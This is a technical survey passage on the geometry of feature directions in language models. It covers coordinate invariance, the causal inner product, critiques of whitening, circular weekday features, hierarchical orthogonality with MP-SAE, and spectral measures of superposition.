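When an invertible matrix A changes the activation h to Ah and each direction w_i to Aw_i, linear dependence, rank and spark stay the same, because Wc = 0 exactly when AWc = 0. Coherence can change. If each probe b_i changes to (Aᵀ)⁻¹b_i, every reading stays the same, including its interference. The readings of a tied readout can change, because it uses Aw_i as the probe, which is not usually equal to (Aᵀ)⁻¹w_i.

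A suitable change of coordinates makes any set of linearly independent directions orthogonal. For the two directions 30 degrees apart in the earlier example, the matrix whose rows are their exact probes, (1, −1.732) and (0, 2), maps them to (1, 0) and (0, 1). No change of coordinates can make linearly dependent directions orthogonal. Changing coordinates doesn't change the spark, and the bound spark ≥ 1 + 1/μ holds in all coordinates, so μ is always at least 1/(spark − 1). For example, three directions in a plane, no two of them on one line, have spark 3, so in any coordinates at least one pair has a cosine of at least 0.5 in absolute value.

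Choosing coordinates amounts to choosing an inner product. If we multiply u and v by A and then take their ordinary inner product, we get uᵀMv in the original coordinates, where M = AᵀA. In the example, M multiplies the product of the first entries by 9, so the inner product is 9 − 1 = 8.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common measurements by which transformations preserve them. Every invertible linear transformation preserves rank and span. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve cosines, and even uniform scaling changes lengths and reconstruction errors. Training a sparse autoencoder therefore depends on the coordinates. After the stretch by 3, for example, errors along the first axis count nine times as much.

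Some parts of a network have no preferred coordinates. An attention head, which moves information between positions in a text, compares a query vector with key vectors using only their inner products. Multiplying every key by an invertible matrix A and every query by (Aᵀ)⁻¹ leaves the model's output unchanged but can change the cosines between keys. KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarities, could therefore discard the keys for different words in two models that compute the same function.

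One could reply that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the angles in those weights are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but say researchers must find the same geometry in separate training runs before attributing it to anything more general.

### The causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) starts from the same ambiguity at a language model's output. The model maps the text so far to a vector λ and has an unembedding vector γ for each possible next word. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ · γ). Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by (Aᵀ)⁻¹ leaves λ · γ unchanged, and therefore all the probabilities. Training depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it does not single out an inner product.

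One proposal is to choose the inner product according to which concepts can vary freely. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. For example, "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of male or female with English or French. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable, because a word cannot undergo both changes at once.

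Causal separability is different from statistical independence. Gender and language would still be causally separable if most French texts were about men. Park and colleagues point out that a probe trained on those texts could learn the correlation. A direction calculated from word pairs would not include it.

The male-to-female direction comes from differences such as γ("queen") − γ("king"), which should all point the same way. These differences act as probes, since the inner product of λ with γ("queen") − γ("king") gives the log-odds of "queen" over "king". Changing only the gender requires adding a vector to λ whose inner product is positive with the gender probe and zero with the probes of all concepts separable from gender. This vector is a feature direction in the sense of h = Wf. These conditions hold in any coordinates and don't require the vector to be aligned with the gender probe.

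A causal inner product is defined as any inner product under which the word-difference directions of causally separable concepts are orthogonal. This definition is based on the intuition that concepts that vary freely should be at right angles. Its advantage is that a concept's probe and its steering vector become the same vector, up to length, in coordinates that turn the causal inner product into the ordinary one. The proof assumes that each concept belongs to a basis in which it is separable from all the others.

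To estimate the inner product, Park and colleagues assume that a randomly chosen vocabulary word has independent readings for any two separable concepts, although their proof requires only that the readings be uncorrelated. Every word is equally likely to be chosen, regardless of how often it appears in real text. If d mutually separable concepts form a basis, the assumption narrows the choice to a family of inner products with d free parameters. They use the simplest member, M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, but acknowledge that they have no principle for preferring it.

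"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-parameter model with 4,096 dimensions, using between 4 and 63 word pairs for each concept. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences within pairs matched the concept's direction much better than differences between random words did. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the estimated inner product, but the directions for verb forms overlapped with one another, as did those for pairs of languages.

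In a further test, steering with enough of the estimated male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely next word after "Long live the" and moved "king" out of the top five. In other contexts, adding the same vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king", as the theory predicts.

Park and colleagues were surprised to find that most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 were nearly orthogonal under the ordinary inner product. The causal inner product mainly removed overlaps with the direction from frequent to infrequent words. In the smaller model Gemma-2B, however, only the causal inner product reflected the concepts' meanings.

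### Orthogonality by default

Whitening multiplies vectors by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix, which makes their entries uncorrelated with equal variance. The estimated causal inner product is the ordinary inner product after whitening. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue that whitening makes almost any directions nearly orthogonal.

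They repeated experiments from a later paper by the same group, which applies the causal inner product to categories such as animals and mammals. Words for joy and sadness were nearly orthogonal, although opposites should arguably have negative cosines. Invented categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", were also nearly orthogonal. Near-orthogonality appeared even with random, untrained unembedding vectors.

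A cosine near zero is weak evidence that two concepts are separable. If a layer had at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly orthogonal, and any made-up classification of the words would then satisfy the predicted orthogonality relations. Real vocabularies have more words than the layer has dimensions, but random directions in d dimensions still have a typical cosine of only 1/√d, or about 0.016 in LLaMA-2. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) nevertheless interprets near-zero causal inner products as a sign of approximate separability.

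A commenter doubted that the category plots could test either side's claim, because the plotted words also determine the axes. That objection does not apply to the steering results, which depend on the model's output.

The overlaps between verb forms or languages are more informative than the zeros, but some may arise because the word lists share words. If whitening made all word vectors orthogonal and equally long, the differences "accepts" − "accept" and "accepted" − "accept" would still have a cosine of 0.5 because both contain "accept". Shared words could also explain why English to French overlaps with French to German but hardly with German to Spanish. They would not explain the overlap between capitalisation and several language pairs, which Park and colleagues suggest comes from the languages' different capitalisation rules.

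The method also has a limited scope. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that a concept such as truthfulness has no corresponding word pairs, and that one pair can fit several concepts. "King" and "queen", for example, differ in gender but are also two ranks of playing card. Park and colleagues also do not apply their theory to a model's middle layers, where researchers usually look for superposition.

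### From uncorrelated values to orthogonal directions

*Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) contrasts two explanations for why the directions of independent features are often not at right angles. Elhage and colleagues attribute the overlaps to crowding, while Park and colleagues attribute them to measuring angles with the wrong inner product.

Whitening can remove overlaps of the second kind, provided the feature values are uncorrelated and there are as many features as dimensions.

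1. Scale the features so that each value has variance 1. If f_i has standard deviation σ_i, divide the value by σ_i and multiply its direction by σ_i, which leaves the activation unchanged.
2. Because the scaled values are uncorrelated, the covariance matrix of the activations is C = WWᵀ, where W now contains the scaled directions. Assume that these directions span the whole space, so that C is invertible.
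3. Whitening multiplies each activation by C^(−1/2), so the new directions are the columns of V = C^(−1/2)W. It follows that VVᵀ = C^(−1/2) C C^(−1/2) = I.
4. If n = d, V is a square matrix, so VVᵀ = I implies VᵀV = I. The entries of VᵀV are the inner products between the new directions. The directions are therefore orthonormal, meaning that they are orthogonal to one another and have length 1.

The last step fails when n exceeds d. VᵀV is then an n × n matrix of rank d, so it cannot be the identity. VVᵀ = I still holds, but it implies only that the directions form a tight frame, not that they are orthogonal.

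When there are more features than dimensions, no choice of inner product can make all the feature directions orthogonal. For example, if three features have directions at 120 degrees to one another in a plane, and their values are uncorrelated with variance 1, the covariance matrix of the activations is 1.5 times the identity. Whitening then shrinks every activation by the same factor and leaves the cosines at −0.5. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, if the values are also uncorrelated with variance 1 and the whitened directions have equal lengths, the root-mean-square cosine between whitened directions is 0.03. This equals the Welch bound, the lowest value possible for that many directions in 1,000 dimensions.

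Even with n = d, the argument holds only if the feature values are uncorrelated. If two features have orthogonal directions but their values have a correlation of 0.5, the cosine between their directions after whitening is −0.5. In general, for two features in two dimensions, the cosine after whitening is the negative of the correlation between their values.

The formula for the causal inner product assumes the n = d case, with vocabulary words in place of inputs and mutually separable concepts in place of features. Nonzero vectors that are mutually orthogonal under any inner product are linearly independent, so a causal inner product cannot exist if more than d concepts with nonzero directions are all separable from one another. A model can still have more than d concepts, because not all of them are separable from one another.

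The two explanations are compatible, since a poor choice of inner product can increase the overlaps between features that crowding already prevents from being orthogonal. Bau mentions methods from his laboratory that use the statistics of a layer's inputs instead of the covariance of the unembedding vectors. He leaves open whether the two corrections are equivalent.

### Weekdays on a circle

Values on orthogonal axes can be uncorrelated and still belong to a single feature. Suppose a layer places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle and each day is equally common. The horizontal and vertical coordinates are uncorrelated, and whitening only rescales the circle. But the coordinates are not independent, since only seven of their possible combinations occur.

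Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, use statistical independence and co-occurrence to decide whether such a representation is one feature or several. A multi-dimensional feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet one of two conditions:

- a and b are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be.
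- The distribution is a mixture of two disjoint parts, one of which has fewer dimensions, so that the two cannot be active together. An example is a feature for dog breeds that gives each breed its own axis.

If no rotation and shift does either, the feature is irreducible. Real data rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes. One score is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, so the score is zero if some rotation makes a and b independent. The other score is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around zero along some direction, and a high share suggests a mixture.

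To find candidates, they grouped a sparse autoencoder's latents by the cosine similarity of their directions. An autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many latents pointing in similar directions, so a group of them can reveal a feature that no single latent captures. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on the two scores combined. For days, the smallest mutual information was 0.95 bits and the largest share in the band was 47.5 percent.

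The circles could arise from word co-occurrence alone, so the researchers tested whether models use them. They asked the models questions such as "Which day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, even though it also has the circles.

The researchers then replaced the point on the circle with the point for another day or month and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, this moved the answer almost as far towards the new day or month as replacing the whole activation did. Moving the point to other positions in the plane showed that Mistral uses mainly the point's angle to determine the day. The points for phrases such as "very late on Monday" fell between the usual positions for Monday and Tuesday.

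In another test, they used the plane found by the autoencoder in layer 8 of Mistral. After the intervention, the score for the original answer was on average 2.01 lower than the score for the new one. With a plane fitted directly to the weekday questions, the difference was 2.58. The autoencoder's plane transferred better to layer 6, where it gave a difference of 2.32 and the fitted plane had almost no effect.

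These interventions are stronger evidence that the circle matters to the computation than the scores are. Engels and colleagues note that their definition is purely statistical and that they found few other interpretable examples. They propose a version of the superposition hypothesis in which each feature can occupy a small subspace. Directions from different subspaces must be nearly orthogonal, but directions within one subspace can be at any angle to each other.

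### Orthogonality between levels of a hierarchy

Costa and colleagues (2025) relax the requirement differently in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. Their directions are conditionally orthogonal if concepts at different levels of a hierarchy are exactly orthogonal, while concepts at the same level can overlap. For instance, the "spaniel" direction, which is what a spaniel adds to the "dog" direction, must be orthogonal to "dog" but can overlap with "poodle".

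This arrangement suits hierarchical data because it avoids interference between features that must occur together (a spaniel is always a dog) and allows it between features that exclude each other (a spaniel is never a poodle). The idea comes from *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), which estimated directions for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. The objection about whitening was aimed at that paper, so it is uncertain how far trained models have this structure.

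Costa and colleagues built MP-SAE, an autoencoder that suits such features because it uses matching pursuit as its encoder. Like the orthogonal matching pursuit described earlier, matching pursuit picks one direction at a time and subtracts its contribution, but it does not refit the values of the directions already chosen. The remainder is therefore guaranteed to be orthogonal only to the latest direction.

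Suppose the parent direction is (1, 0, 0) and two child directions are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). If the parent has value 1.5, the first child has value 1 and the second child is absent, the activation is (1.5, 1, 0). Taking the dot product of this activation with all three directions at once gives 1.5, 1 and 0.6, so the second child appears to be present. Matching pursuit instead subtracts the parent's component first, leaving (0, 1, 0), and then the first child's, leaving zero, so it assigns no value to the second child.

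The main experiment used artificial data with 20 concepts in 20 dimensions: 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Every input contained exactly one parent. Each parent with children appeared in 20 percent of inputs, and each of the other eight in 5 percent. When a parent with children was present, each of its children had a 20 percent chance of appearing, but siblings never appeared together. An input therefore had 1.36 active concepts on average. The researchers started with orthogonal directions, then mixed the siblings' directions so that they overlapped.

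They compared MP-SAE with three other autoencoders, taking the median of ten runs. When siblings overlapped little, the ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders kept the similarities between siblings but merged children with their parents, as in absorption. A Matryoshka autoencoder separated the levels but gave siblings negative cosines absent from the true directions. MP-SAE recovered both the separation between levels and the similarities between siblings when overlap was low or moderate. At high overlap it recovered both less accurately, and eventually it kept the levels apart but distorted the angles between siblings.

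The test had only as many concepts as dimensions, and it used the kind of hierarchy that MP-SAE was built for. Costa and colleagues do not present MP-SAE as a generally better autoencoder, and they warn that it may be poorly suited to data without a hierarchy.

They also trained autoencoders on four vision models, with 25 times as many latents as dimensions. MP-SAE reconstructed the activations better than the other autoencoders at similar sparsity. To measure overlap, they added up the absolute cosines between one direction and a group of others, and took the largest total for each group size. For groups of one, this total is the coherence. The directions in MP-SAE's full dictionary overlapped more than those in the other dictionaries, but the latents it used together overlapped less. The second result follows partly from the algorithm, since each step works on a remainder orthogonal to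 the last direction chosen, so it is weak evidence that the vision models themselves have conditionally orthogonal features.

### Beyond pairs of directions

A list of cosines can also make it hard to see how a large set of directions fits together. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in one plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the axis perpendicular to it. The matrix of pairwise inner products, WᵀW, shows two separate blocks when each group's features are listed together, but shuffling the features scatters the blocks.

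The matrix WWᵀ does not depend on the order of the features. Its eigenvalue is 1.5 for every direction in the plane of the triangle and 2 for the axis. Ivanov and colleagues define a feature's spectral measure as the share of its squared length that belongs to each eigenvalue. All of the squared length of "rock" belongs to 1.5 and all of that of "heads" belongs to 2, so the measure separates the two groups. In this example, the inverse of each eigenvalue also gives the number of dimensions per feature, which is 2/3 for the triangle and 1/2 for the pair.

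In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, when features use all the available capacity, each feature provably lies within one eigenspace, the set of directions that share an eigenvalue. The features in each eigenspace form a tight frame.

Pairwise inner products determine a set of directions up to rotation and reflection, so they contain all the geometric information. The spectral measure can lose some of this information. For example, two triangles in perpendicular planes give WWᵀ a single eigenvalue of 1.5, so all six features have the same spectral measure. The pairwise cosines distinguish the triangles because the cosine between any two features from different triangles is zero. The spectral measure also depends on the inner product. Multiplying the features by the inverse square root of WWᵀ makes every eigenvalue 1, after which even "rock" and "heads" have the same spectral measure.

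Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two reasons for features to share dimensions. Topics such as marine biology and abstract algebra might share them because they rarely occur together (incidental interference), while days of the week might share them because their order matters (structural interference). The angles alone do not show which reason applies. Toy models arrange three sparse features in a triangle even when the features are statistically independent and have no cyclic relationship like that of rock, paper and scissors.
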